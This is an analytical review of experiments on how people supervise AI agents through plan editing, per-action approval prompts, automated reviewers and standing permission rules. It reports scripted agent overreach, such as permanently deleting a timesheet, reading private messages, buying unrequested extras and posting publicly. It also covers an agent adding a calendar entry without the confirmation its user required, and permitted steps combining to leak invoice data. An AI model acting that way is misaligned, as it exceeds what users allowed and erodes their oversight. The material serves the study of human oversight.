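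### A "more stable" benefit?

He and colleagues predicted that approving actions would improve performance (hypothesis H4), but they report that the results don't support this. They are nevertheless more favourable in their conclusion, where they write that involvement in execution brings "a more stable positive impact" than involvement in planning.

This is defensible as a comparison with planning, since editing plans significantly lowered execution accuracy for the alarms, while approving actions didn't significantly lower it for any task. But "stable" and "positive" both go too far. In the filtered data, which He and colleagues used for this test, approval raised execution accuracy in five of twelve comparisons (six tasks, each with two kinds of plan), lowered it in six and left one unchanged. The only significant improvement was for the Japan trip, so it would be fairer to say that approval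 helped a lot in one task and made little reliable difference in the others.

The alarm, flight and trip tasks all had good plans, but in the alarm and flight tasks the agent succeeded slightly more often without the user. Later papers may repeat the more favourable account in the experiment's abstract. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of how people divide work with agents, follows that abstract closely, reporting that the agents succeed when the plan is good and users stay involved in execution.

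Anyone can settle the matter by rerunning the tests without the filter, using the code, data and interfaces that He and colleagues released as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025).

### Which errors a user could have caught

Execution accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the plan. Across all four groups, it was 1.8% for low-quality plans, 59% for medium-quality plans and 66.7% for high-quality plans. If the plan is bad enough, a user who sees only the actions has little chance of correcting the result, as the currency trades illustrate.

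He and colleagues also examined what went wrong when the plan was fine. They looked at 717 task runs with a high-quality plan, of which 235 ended in a wrong result:

| What went wrong | Share of failures | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, wrong detail | 48.9% | A normal-looking card with a wrong value in it |
| No valid action | 48.5% | No usable action, or one with a value missing |
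| Wrong tool | 2.6% | A card for something the step didn't call for |

An invalid action should be the easiest of these to notice, because the agent visibly fails to do its job. The user can then pick a tool and fill in the form. A wrong tool is also fairly easy to notice, but it accounted for only about six failures. Some wrong details are harder to notice than others. Anyone who remembers the request can see that an alarm is set for 7:30 in the evening instead of the morning, but users can't judge whether "route 1" is correct without the itineraries.

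These percentages come mainly from one task. In the two groups that used the agent's own plan, the Japan trip accounts for about 108 of the 125 wrong results in the three tasks with good plans. The analysis also includes people who approved actions, so some of the 235 failures are errors that users had a chance to fix and didn't, or errors they introduced. A count of each kind would have been useful.

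The experiment also tested only part of what users can contribute. Participants did tasks for somebody else and had the same written request as the agent. They couldn't object that they hate early flights or have already been to Disneyland, because the scoring followed the request and not their wishes. Real users can raise such objections, so approving each action may improve their results more than it did here. No group did the tasks without an agent, so the results can't show whether people did better with one than they would have done alone.

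### What carries over to current agents

The agent's error rates are out of date. GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to produce a valid action from a perfect plan, and the currency trades went wrong because this particular agent was limited to one action per step. A current agent would very likely make both trades without help.

Current agents still fail at longer and harder tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest public model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The figure is OpenAI's own, and these tasks are far more demanding than setting an alarm.

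Scores on booking tasks are scarcer and soon go out of date. *τ-bench* (2024) tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline, including changes to flight reservations. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of 50 airline tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 16%, but both models are more than a year old. These scores were also partly due to flaws in the test. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 of the 50 tasks because of problems such as wrong answer keys and unclear instructions.

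Reports from people who have tried to book travel suggest that consumer products remain unreliable in more ordinary ways. In The Business Times' *Last to board*, a reporter asked the assistant of the Indian travel site Ixigo to arrange a trip to a conference in Mumbai, and it showed flights for the wrong week. The company's co-chief executive blamed Ixigo's limits on where the assistant could look things up. He also said that travellers want to approve key decisions, partly because this limits costly mistakes. The reporter noticed the error, but a date that is a week out is easy to spot if you know when you need to travel.

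Newer tests of agents provide little evidence about whether people would notice subtler errors, because they often use simulated users instead of people. In the shop tasks of τ-bench, the agent has to explain an exchange and get an explicit "yes" before making it, but a simulated customer gives the answer. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares full automation with different degrees of human participation, much as He and colleagues did, but its users are also language models, by default GPT-4.1. Simulated users don't act bored or rush to finish unless their designers make them do so, and boredom and haste determine how well approval works.

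The 2025 experiment is still useful for understanding how people oversee agents, but its high rate of overrides probably won't hold for more capable ones. Participants worked with an agent that was often visibly wrong, and people may look less closely at one that is usually right. The flight and alarm tasks came closest to working with a capable agent, and approving each action did not improve results on them. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the losses, but a better model is no easier for a user to improve on.

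The difficulty of judging a plausible proposal should also carry over to other models, because it depends on what the user can see, not on which model made the proposal. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a writer for the travel magazine asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún, with fixed dates and baggage rules. After 21 minutes the agent found one for $767, filled in the passenger details and asked whether to go ahead. Nothing in the question suggested a problem, and the writer learned that the same trip was available for $138 less only by running a separate search, which took under ten seconds.

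## Whether approving each action calibrated trust: the same experiment's other half

He and colleagues also expected people who approved the agent's actions to become better judges of its results. For every task in the 248-person experiment, they asked participants whether they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome. Their answers were right about 65% of the time, whether or not they had approved the actions.

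### Why approval should have made users more critical

The reasoning behind the prediction (hypothesis H3) is that a user who checks every action has more chances to find a mistake, and that finding one will make the user more careful about trusting the outcome.

This prediction sounds sensible, but it partly conflicts with the other one, that approval would improve results. A user who notices that the agent has wrongly picked route 1 for the Japan trip can replace it with route 2. The result is then right, and the user should trust it. Being more critical therefore improves calibration only when the user suspects an error but doesn't fix it.

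The calibration score gives a point for trusting a correctly set alarm or distrusting the incomplete currency trades, and nothing for trusting the trip along route 1 or doubting a correct flight booking. To see what the average score depends on, let $a$ be the share of results that are right, $r$ the share of right results that users trust, and $w$ the share of wrong results that they trust. Then the calibration score is

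$$C = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

A user who trusts the agent blindly and answers "yes" every time has $r = w = 1$, so $C = a$ and the user's score equals the agent's performance.

### What the scores were

The table gives the calibration scores that He and colleagues published. The figure in brackets is the accuracy of the same task runs, which is also what users would have scored by trusting everything. (For edited plans, both figures leave out tasks in which the user had made the plan worse.)

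| Task | Agent's plan, automatic actions | Agent's plan, approved actions | Edited plan, automatic actions | Edited plan, approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 48% (0%) | 44% (0%) | 51% (10%) | 49% (14%) |
| Credit card | 78% (78%) | 83% (72%) | 71% (69%) | 80% (78%) |
| TV repair | 51% (44%) | 41% (42%) | 60% (42%) | 47% (53%) |
| Alarms | 94% (95%) | 92% (89%) | 88% (94%) | 86% (88%) |
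| Flights | 89% (98%) | 92% (91%) | 96% (100%) | 94% (98%) |
| Trip to Japan | 37% (6%) | 38% (23%) | 28% (4%) | 42% (23%) |
| **Average** | **66% (54%)** | **65% (53%)** | **64% (50%)** | **65% (58%)** |

Approval made no significant difference in any task. A rough calculation from the spread of people's scores puts its average effect between a 5-point loss and a 5-point gain, so the experiment rules out a large benefit on these tasks but not a small one.

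After the last task, participants also filled in a standard questionnaire on how reliable and predictable they found the agent, what they thought of its developers' intentions, and how much they trusted it in general. Average scores on the four scales were between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5, and neither approving actions nor editing plans changed them significantly. In the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, having a little control made people more satisfied and more willing to use the model.

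### What a user who trusts everything would score

The agent was right about 90% of the time on alarms and flights, so people's scores of around 90% on these tasks don't show that they judged well. In six of the eight cells for these tasks, people would have scored higher by trusting every result. For example, when flights ran automatically, the results were right 98% of the time but people scored 89%, so at least 9% of them must have distrusted a correct booking.

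This problem gets worse as agents improve. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right. A careful user who spots 25 of the 50 wrong results and needlessly doubts 48 of the right ones scores about 93%. Someone who trusts everything spots no errors and scores 95%. If the errors are serious, the careful user is a much better supervisor. Reporting $r$ and $w$ separately would show this, but He and colleagues' published averages don't.

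Approval records alone are even less informative. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a log of accept and reject decisions gives no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad. In their experiment, He and colleagues at least compared people's beliefs with what had happened.

The published figures do give $w$ for the currency trades. Nobody who used the agent's own plan ended up with both trades, so every calibrated answer was "no". Therefore, 52% of people trusted the incomplete result under automation, and 56% trusted it after approving each action.

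For the Japan trip, the share of people who trusted a wrong result can be estimated with a calculation that is not in the paper. Of the people who approved actions on the agent's own plan, 38% had a belief that matched the result. The other 62% either trusted a wrong trip or doubted a correct one. Only 23% had a correct trip, so at least 62 − 23 = 39% trusted a wrong one. The share could be as high as 62% if everyone with a correct trip trusted it.

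### Noticing an error and fixing it

Approval raised accuracy on the Japan trip from 6% to 23% but left calibration almost unchanged, at 37% and 38%. Accuracy can rise without calibration rising because noticing an error counts the same toward the calibration score whether or not the user can do anything about it.

Under automation, a user who notices the wrong route can only distrust the result, which scores a point. With approval, the same user can fix the route and trust the result, which also scores a point. A user who misses the error trusts the wrong trip in both cases and scores zero. So approval can let users correct many errors without changing calibration, as long as the same number of people notice them.

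The numbers fit this account fairly well. Under automation, about 23 of 63 people had a belief that matched the result, and at least 19 of them distrusted a wrong trip. With approval, about 24 of 64 had a matching belief, and 15 people ended up with the right trip. It looks as if roughly a third of people in each group noticed the problem, and approval let some of them solve it. This is a real benefit, though it differs from the one H3 predicts.

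It also means that users are least likely to question the wrong results that remain after approval. If everyone with the right trip trusted it, about 40 of the 49 people with a wrong trip also trusted theirs, or 82%. The same calculation for automation gives 40 of 59, or 68%. The groups are small and the assumption is generous, so the gap may not be real. Still, most users who approved every action and got a wrong result saw nothing wrong with it.

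Calibration was better with approval in the credit card task but worse in the TV repair task, though none of the differences is significant. In the credit card task with the agent's own plan, the calibration of users who approved each action was 11 points higher than blind trust would have given, while users under automation only matched blind trust. In the TV repair task, calibration was lower with approval by 10 points with the agent's plan and by 13 with edited plans. Perhaps users who had replaced the duplicate booking with something harmless were unsure whether that had worked.

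### Less confidence and more effort

In every task, He and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. People who neither edited plans nor approved actions were the most confident. Those who approved actions were significantly less confident in the execution than this group, whether or not they had also edited the plan.

Lower confidence may be an improvement when only about half the results are right. Someone who was 90% sure of every result and is now 75% sure is closer to the agent's actual accuracy. But they still can't tell which results are wrong, so they don't know which booking to cancel. They could tell more easily if their confidence fell further for wrong results than for right ones, but the calibration scores don't show that it did.

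People's sense of risk followed a similar pattern. Across all groups, those who saw a task as riskier were less likely to trust its execution (a correlation of −0.16), but they were no better at spotting mistakes, as perceived risk had no correlation with calibration (0.00).

Participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales. Approving actions significantly affected two of them: people reported more effort and rated their own performance as worse, although their results under the agent's own plan were about the same as under automation. Editing plans affected three others, increasing mental demand, time pressure and frustration. So approving actions seems less unpleasant than editing plans, which is consistent with it harming the results less.

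### Experienced and trusting users

Participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants had slightly worse calibration in execution (a correlation of −0.20), as did those with a greater general tendency to trust automated systems (−0.17). These correlations account for about 4% and 3% of the differences in calibration between people. Neither factor was significantly correlated with getting the task right.

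Experience may make people complacent, which could partly explain these correlations, but the choice of tasks could also produce them. Nearly everybody trusted the correct alarms and flights, so unusually trusting people differed from the rest mostly in believing wrong results. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the correlation might well reverse, because habitual doubters would then be wrong most often. These figures are therefore a poor reason to give experienced users of current agents more prompts.

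### Were the plans too convincing?

He and colleagues blame the miscalibration on plans that look right when they aren't. Even the flawed plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and saw no room for improvement. More than 80% of the comments about the agent were positive, although barely half its results were correct. He and colleagues cite a similar finding from a fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024), in which people relied too much on a language model's convincing explanations when the model was wrong.

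Their data support this explanation more strongly than they point out. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, everyone saw the same plan for each task, so its calibration score shows exactly how many people trusted it:

| Plan | Quality (out of 5) | Trusted it, automatic actions | Trusted it, approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2 | 89% | 80% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 89% |
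| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 97% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 97% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 84% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 81% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the good ones. More people trusted the plan that led the agent to book the same TV repair twice than trusted the plan for the Japan trip, which had no flaws. People who trusted the credit card plan scored zero for that judgment, but it was more defensible than a zero implies, because 78% of the automatic runs of that plan counted as correct.

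This also explains the strong correlation (0.72) that He and colleagues found between the quality of a plan and calibrated trust in it. If people trust nearly every plan, their trust will usually be justified when the plan is good and misplaced when it is bad, even if they aren't calibrating it. He and colleagues instead take the correlation to mean that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good.

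Convincing plans can't fully explain the misplaced trust, though. For the currency trades, trust dropped from 89% in the plan to 52% in the result under automation, and from 80% to 56% with approval. Something in the execution, probably seeing one transaction where there should have been two, made many people sceptical, and it did so just as well without approval. On the Japan trip, the plan was fine and people went wrong over an action, the choice of route 1. The experiment also never tested whether the plans' polish misled people, because no group saw the same mistakes in a clumsier plan.

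### Other reasons for the null result

The yes-or-no question may have been too coarse. A user whose belief in a result drops from 95% to 60% after a suspicious card would probably still answer "yes". Confidence did change on the finer scale, so approval may have raised doubts too small to change a "yes" to a "no".

Participants also had little feedback to learn from. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use language models, describes calibration as a loop in which the user decides whether to trust an answer, acts on it, sees the result and adjusts their trust. The procedure that He and colleagues describe has no step at which participants found out whether a result was right, so approving a bad action looked the same to them as approving a good one. Outside the laboratory, someone who books the wrong flight will eventually find out.

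Even with feedback, six tasks give people little evidence about an AI's accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy for each kind of task. Over 7,200 trials, people changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence) prescribes.

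Suppose a user starts out believing that an agent is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in eight tasks out of ten. They then see three successes and three failures. Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to 11 out of 16, or 69%. If they update only half as much, they end up at about 74%, still far above the 50% success rate they have just seen.

Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs about the AI carried over from one kind of task to the next. If people finished one task 10 points more optimistic about the AI, they started the next 3 to 4 points more optimistic, even though the AI's accuracy differed between the tasks. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each person was given six unrelated tasks in random order, so someone who had just watched the agent handle the alarms perfectly may have been more inclined to trust its handling of the TV repair. However,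 Biswas and colleagues studied single answers that people either accepted or replaced with their own work, not chains of actions.

Finally, the cards may have lacked the information that people needed. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an extreme case, an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. No task fully succeeded, because different faults inside a program can produce the same output. The card that proposed route 1 had a similar defect.

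He and colleagues could separate several of these explanations with modest changes to their design. They could ask participants how likely each result is to be right instead of asking for a yes or no, then tell half of them whether it was right, and run thirty tasks instead of six. If approval still made no difference for the participants who got feedback, lack of practice would be an unlikely explanation.

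### Looking at steps and working them out

A companion experiment suggests that it matters whether people see an AI's steps or work through them. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people judged ten factual claims using extracts from Wikipedia. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI broke each claim into three smaller facts and got seven of the ten claims right.

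One group saw only the AI's verdict, and a second also saw its three steps. A third group had to judge each of the three facts before seeing the AI's own judgment, and the fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

He, Hemmer and colleagues used two measures of reliance instead of one calibration score, which keeps opposite mistakes separate. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, so blind trust is visible even when the AI is usually right.

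| What participants did | Final answer right | Switched when they should | Stood firm when they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the verdict only | 71% | 60% | 73% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 67% | 54% | 47% |
| Judged each step first | 66% | 48% | 65% |
| Judged each step and rated documents | 62% | 52% | 46% |

Seeing the steps made people significantly more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Judging the steps themselves mostly undid this, but their final answers were no better, and the differences in switching were too small to be reliable. (Standing firm could only matter on the three claims that the AI got wrong, so those percentages are rough.)

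Judging each step made people more critical of the AI's advice, as H3 would predict, but they were more critical of good advice as well as bad. For example, when the AI wrongly endorsed a false claim about a moth from New Guinea, 26% of people who judged each step caught the error, compared with 9% of those who saw only the verdict. But on a true claim about a Native American chief, which the AI got right, only 50% of people who judged each step gave the correct answer, compared with 80% of those who saw only the verdict.

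An approval card shows the user the agent's choice before the user makes one, so it is closer to showing people the AI's steps than to having them judge each step first. A card that asked "Which route do you want?" before revealing the agent's pick might get more independent judgment from users. Going by this experiment, it would also take more effort and might not improve the final result.

The other findings largely agree with those on agents. Scores on the trust scales did not differ significantly between the groups by the study's strict standard. People who had judged the steps became less confident after seeing the AI's advice, and those who also rated documents reported the most mental demand. Participants with a greater tendency to trust were again worse at resisting wrong advice (a correlation of −0.24). However, the experiment provides little evidence about errors that spread from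 one step to the next, because the three facts in each claim were largely independent and nobody was supervising actions.

### Trust when the agent acts without asking

In some newer studies that follow people's trust across several agent actions, whether the agent asked first matters a great deal. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. When the agent emailed a professor, the students' trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) and their wish to be asked first was highest (4.65). Choosing which file to hand in as a final assignment had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction, perhaps because the students could check the file themselves.

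Students regretted handing over a task when the agent acted without showing them the action first, even if they rated the result a success. When Pochampally and colleagues write that participants "calibrated trust per task", they mean that trust varied from task to task. They didn't test whether trust was higher when the agent was right, so their result doesn't contradict the null result on calibration.

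*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separated the two things by keeping the outcomes correct. Thirty people read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week and rated their trust on days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterwards. The session fits the calendar and does no harm.

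After a switch like this from asking to not asking, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When the agent went back to doing what the user wanted, trust rose by only 1.27 points. People who saw the agent behave well, then badly, then well again ended at 3.43, down from 4.43, although they rated its last action as entirely appropriate. They were reading about somebody else's agent and gave only three ratings to cover a week, but the drop is large.

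Language models asked to judge trust from similar logs reacted much less. Oh and colleagues found that the models' trust ratings mostly tracked how well the agent did the work, even when it ignored the user's wishes about approval. Experiments that measure trust with simulated users may therefore miss this effect.

This drop of nearly two points contrasts with He and colleagues' finding that approval left the trust scales unchanged, probably because nobody in their automated groups had asked to approve anything. Each participant knew only one arrangement and had no reason to feel ignored. Approval prompts may do little for trust when they are simply part of the product, but users quickly lose trust in an agent that skips a prompt they asked for.

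By the yes-or-no score, people who stop trusting an agent whose results are all correct have become worse calibrated. That seems too harsh. An agent that ignores an instruction to ask before adding a calendar entry may also ignore one to ask before making a payment, so the user has learned something about the agent even if the calendar is correct.

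## How many bad actions people stop: experiments with approval prompts

An agent that always asks first depends on its user to refuse the bad actions. The 248-person experiment can't show how often users refuse them, because its screen had no button for simply refusing. In two experiments from 2026, people allowed or denied scripted actions, some of which the agent should not have proposed. People who decided on every action stopped about 60% of the bad ones in the first experiment. In the second, they stopped between 45% and 76%, depending on how much the prompt showed them.

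### A day with seven unrequested actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant had to sort the user's inbox and calendar, get them to the airport and finish their trip plans. The user's goals required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant called the airport to confirm the flight, bought travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently deleted an old work timesheet, read the user's bank transactions and private messages, and posted publicly that the user was travelling.

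Everyone saw the same one-line descriptions, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". The descriptions didn't show whether the user had asked for the action, so people had to compare each one with the task themselves.

Yan compared three arrangements, each with a different group. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. In the second, 44 people decided on only ten actions, which an automated reviewer passed to them after letting the other eight run. In the third, 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

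| | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

A user could block all the overreach by refusing every action, so the share of required actions completed also matters. That share was 94.1% for people who approved each action, 96.9% for people with the automated reviewer, and also high for people with standing rules.

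No group let the agent run unchecked, but if one had, all 18 actions would have gone ahead. The average person who was asked to approve each action blocked about 4.2 of the 7 overreach actions and about 0.65 of the 11 required ones (calculated from Yan's percentages). That seems a good result for a little over two minutes of work.

But this trade-off depends on how often the agent overreaches. These users stopped about 60% of overreach ($d$ in the break-even model) and refused about 6% of required actions ($f$). At those rates, they stop more overreach than required actions only if overreach makes up more than about 9% of the agent's proposed actions. In Yan's script it made up 39%. If it made up 2%, 1,000 actions would include 20 cases of overreach, and users would stop 12 of them while refusing about 58 of the 980 required actions. This might still be worthwhile if the 12 included a permanent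 deletion and the user could easily run the 58 again.

### Letting a model sort the prompts

Michael and Roesner found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

Yan's reviewer was a language model that judged each action once, before the experiment began. It sent all seven overreach actions to the user for approval, along with three required ones: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Users with the reviewer saw the same seven bad actions as users who were asked about every action, and eight fewer harmless prompts, but they blocked slightly less overreach. Yan didn't test this difference, but a gap of under 6 points could easily be chance in groups of this size.

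The reviewer reduced the number of prompts by 44% but the total time spent on them by only 16%, because people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. They may have looked more carefully because the instructions told them the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Or perhaps the eight actions that ran automatically were the quickest to approve.

The experiment covers only the best case for this arrangement, because the reviewer sent all the overreach to users. Real reviewers miss some, and Yan cites a test by Zimo Ji and colleagues (2026) in which automated permission systems missed some actions that should have gone to the user when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. If a reviewer sent users only 80% of the overreach and they still blocked 54% of what they saw, the two together would stop 43% of it.

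### Why people's own rules stopped less

Standing rules stopped 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8 to 32 points) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3 to 26), even though they seem to give users the most control by letting them decide in advance what the agent may do. Only the difference from per-action approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for testing several comparisons.

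Most of the rules didn't settle anything. Of the 140 rules that people set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". For the 245 overreach actions in this group, this had the following effect:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 run.
- "Ask" rules sent 199 to the user, who approved 133 of them, or 66.8%.

So 148 overreach actions went ahead, and users had personally approved 90% of them.

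One reason people chose "ask" is that the categories were broad. A rule about spending money had to cover both the ride the user wanted and the lounge pass nobody had mentioned. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about two examples in each category, such as a small necessary fee and an optional add-on. In the standing-rules group, people answered the two examples differently in 66 cases, and in 53 of those they set the rule to "ask".

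Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Both private-data actions in the script were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what the assistant would try to read later, so it was reasonable to keep the option of allowing access.

It is harder to explain why people with standing rules then approved so much of the overreach they saw. People asked to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreach they saw, and people with the automated reviewer allowed 46%. People with standing rules were more likely than either group to approve each of the seven actions. This comparison is a little unfair, because users who had set a "never" rule didn't see the prompts they would probably have refused. But even with all 245 actions included, 60% of the overreach went ahead under standing rules.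 The number of prompts can't explain this either, because users with the automated reviewer saw about as many. Perhaps people who have just set up their own safeguards assume that whatever still reaches them is acceptable, but Yan didn't collect people's reasons.

People also went back on their earlier answers. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had answered "never" to an example, set its category to "ask" anyway, and then received a prompt for the same kind of action. They approved the action in 24 of these cases. It seems easier to rule out optional purchases in general than to turn down a specific one, such as a $25 lounge pass on the way to the airport.

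Users would probably not notice that standing rules protected them less. Participants in all three groups felt in control, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the other arrangements.

Yan suggests that an agent could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions, for instance by offering to allow messages to someone the user has approved several times. This would replace some "ask" rules with standing decisions. But a rule learned from approvals would also repeat the user's mistakes, and users in this group approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

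The main weakness of the comparison is that 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group were not assigned at random. Yan recruited them later, for this group alone, after randomly assigning the earlier participants. If the later recruits were more easygoing, standing rules would look worse than they are. Among the people assigned at random, though, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 points compared with per-action approval and 19 compared with the reviewer. Only 16 of those people had standing rules, so these figures are rough.

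Participants in all three groups were also role-playing. The bank transactions weren't theirs, and the session took about 11 minutes. People might protect their own messages more carefully, or less carefully if they were busy with something else.

### Approving a helpful extra

Every approval of an unrequested action counts as a failure in the experiment. This is debatable for the phone call to the airport, which costs nothing and might reveal a cancelled flight. Of the 34 people asked to approve or reject each action, 30 allowed the call. About a third allowed each of the other unrequested actions, except the public post about travelling, which 7 allowed.

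*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what the user's literal words require, what the user would want, and what a company's or regulator's rules permit. An agent that is asked to "check my balance" and also fetches the transaction history has done more than the words require, but some users may be glad of it. The paper measures agents by the literal standard and doesn't claim that every extra action is unwelcome. People asked to judge the extra actions mostly rated them "unwanted" or "neutral", especially if the request had been precise.

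By the second standard, approving the phone call is not an error, because the agent asks to find out whether the user wants something, and a user who says yes has authorised it. The order of the three arrangements stays the same when the call is excluded. People who approved each action blocked 68% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those with the automated reviewer and 45% for those with standing rules (again calculated from Yan's counts).

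The same defence may apply to some people who bought the insurance, but it is less convincing for the 12 of 34 who let the assistant permanently delete a work timesheet. They may have assumed that the assistant had a reason. At the end of the session, Yan asked everyone whether they were fine with each action that had gone ahead. Their answers would help separate extra actions people welcomed from mistakes, but the answers aren't in the results.

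### When every step looks harmless

A user who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" can remember that they didn't ask for one, but other bad actions are harder to recognise. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

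Each step can look acceptable by itself, because copying rows into a file sends nothing to anyone, and the user asked the agent to send a file to the auditor. Only the two steps together break the user's restriction. A prompt that shows the tool, the recipient and the file name doesn't show where the file's contents came from, which the user needs to know to notice the violation.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is one a reviewer can recognise from the action alone, such as a transfer to someone the user has ruled out. The wrong date in the Amsterdam flight search causes a problem similar to a cumulative violation, because the booking that follows looks correct.

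To find out what a prompt needs to show, they had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe. Twenty people used each of four prompt designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
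| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 68% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 82% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests with the shortest prompt and fewer than a quarter with the last design. However, they took about twice as long with the last design and found the work considerably more demanding. Someone who answers 20 prompts a day would spend roughly 11 minutes on them instead of 5 or 6.

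The prompt in Claude Code shows a one-line description and the exact command, so it is closest to the second design. Reviewers shown that design approved 43% of the unsafe requests. Programmers reviewing their own project may do better, since they already know much of what the log would show.

### Better judgment or just more refusals?

People also refused more benign requests as the prompts grew, so part of the improvement could be general suspicion. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates such suspicion from a better ability to tell bad requests from benign ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show why this matters with an extreme case in which language models reviewed another model's recommendations. As the accompanying account of the work became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one reviewer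 rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The models caught nearly all the errors either way, so the extra detail made this reviewer more likely to reject recommendations without making it more useful.

Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that people refuse and $F$ the share of benign requests that they refuse. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

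$Z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The index $d'$ (unrelated to the $d$ of the break-even model) measures how well people tell unsafe requests from benign ones, and is 0 if they refuse both equally often. The threshold $c$ measures how unsafe a request must seem before they refuse it, and it falls as they become more suspicious.

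With the short description, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 benign ones:

$$d' = Z(0.450) - Z(0.083) = -0.126 - (-1.383) = 1.26$$

The same calculation gives 1.45 with the details of the action, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the combined consequence. People therefore became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. They also became more suspicious, as $c$ fell from 0.75 to 0.19.

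People getting better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones accounts for an estimated 18 of the 31 points by which unsafe approvals fell, and greater suspicion accounts for the rest. If people had only become more suspicious, refusing 14% of benign requests as they did with the last design but telling requests apart no better than with the first, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests instead of 24%.

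These values are imprecise estimates from the pooled counts of 20 people per design. Even if all the decisions were independent, the rise in $d'$ from the first design to the last could be anything from about 0 to 1.1. The drop in unsafe approvals is much more certain than how much of it came from judgment and how much from suspicion.

For comparison, the people who approved each action in Yan's experiment had a $d'$ of about 1.8, although they saw only one-line prompts and spent about 8 seconds on each. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that a short prompt is enough to spot an unrequested purchase and not enough to spot a file with the wrong contents.

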